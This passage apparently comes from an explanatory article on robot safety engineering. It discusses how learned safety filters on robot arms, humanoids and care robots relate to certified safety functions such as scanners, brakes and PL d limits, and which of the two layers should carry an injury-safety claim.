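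On hardware, the policies succeeded in 85 per cent of peg trials, 56 per cent of leg trials and 15 per cent of drawer trials. These rates do not show whether the arm pushed gently enough, because the team excluded the trials that matter most for a force constraint, those in which the arm pushed hard enough to tear the hole or tabletop from its mounting.

The learned filter also has to act before the certified monitor does. If the monitor stops the arm when a person is 1.3 m away, the filter should start slowing it well before that, perhaps at 2 m. A filter set to react at 1.2 m would have no effect because the arm would already have stopped. Engineers can copy the certified limits into the simulator with a margin, as with the wrist joints, and log every protective stop on hardware as a failure of the learned layer.

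### Which layer should carry the safety claim?

Many safety engineers would base a claim about injury only on certified functions. Ten clean trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent per run, while PL d allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. The first figure covers whole runs and the second covers faults in a single function, but no plausible number of robot trials would close a gap that large. If the safety claim rests on a scanner and a brake, the team can also retrain the policy every week without repeating the assessment, as long as the speed, load and stopping distance stay within the assessed limits.

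Learned filters can protect against hazards that certified functions do not measure. For example, when people tugged the S40 with a rope, the gameplay filter prevented most of its falls. Omitting the filter because it is uncertified would make the robot more dangerous. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* observes that researchers usually study industrial standards and learned safety methods separately, so there is little evidence on how well the two work together.

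These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a learned filter can be worth using even if it isn't reliable enough to support a safety claim. Engineers can often base the claim on something else that a certified function measures. No certified function predicts whether a humanoid will fall, but a certified scanner can detect whether anyone is within 2.9 m of it. The learned filter reduces the number of falls, and the scanner keeps people out of reach when one happens. The scanner has to trigger a response that is safe even if the robot falls, and its range has to cover the whole fall.

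Stopping the robot whenever someone comes within a set distance doesn't work when the task requires contact. A care robot cannot keep 2.9 m away from the patient it is lifting, and a protective stop halfway through the lift leaves the patient suspended in its arms. Mechanical features can remove part of the risk, such as a wide base that stays upright without power, brakes that hold the arms in place, and a sling that supports the patient if the grip fails. If the patient's safety would still depend on a learned controller, there is no established way to certify that controller under current standards, and the robot should not lift people outside supervised trials.
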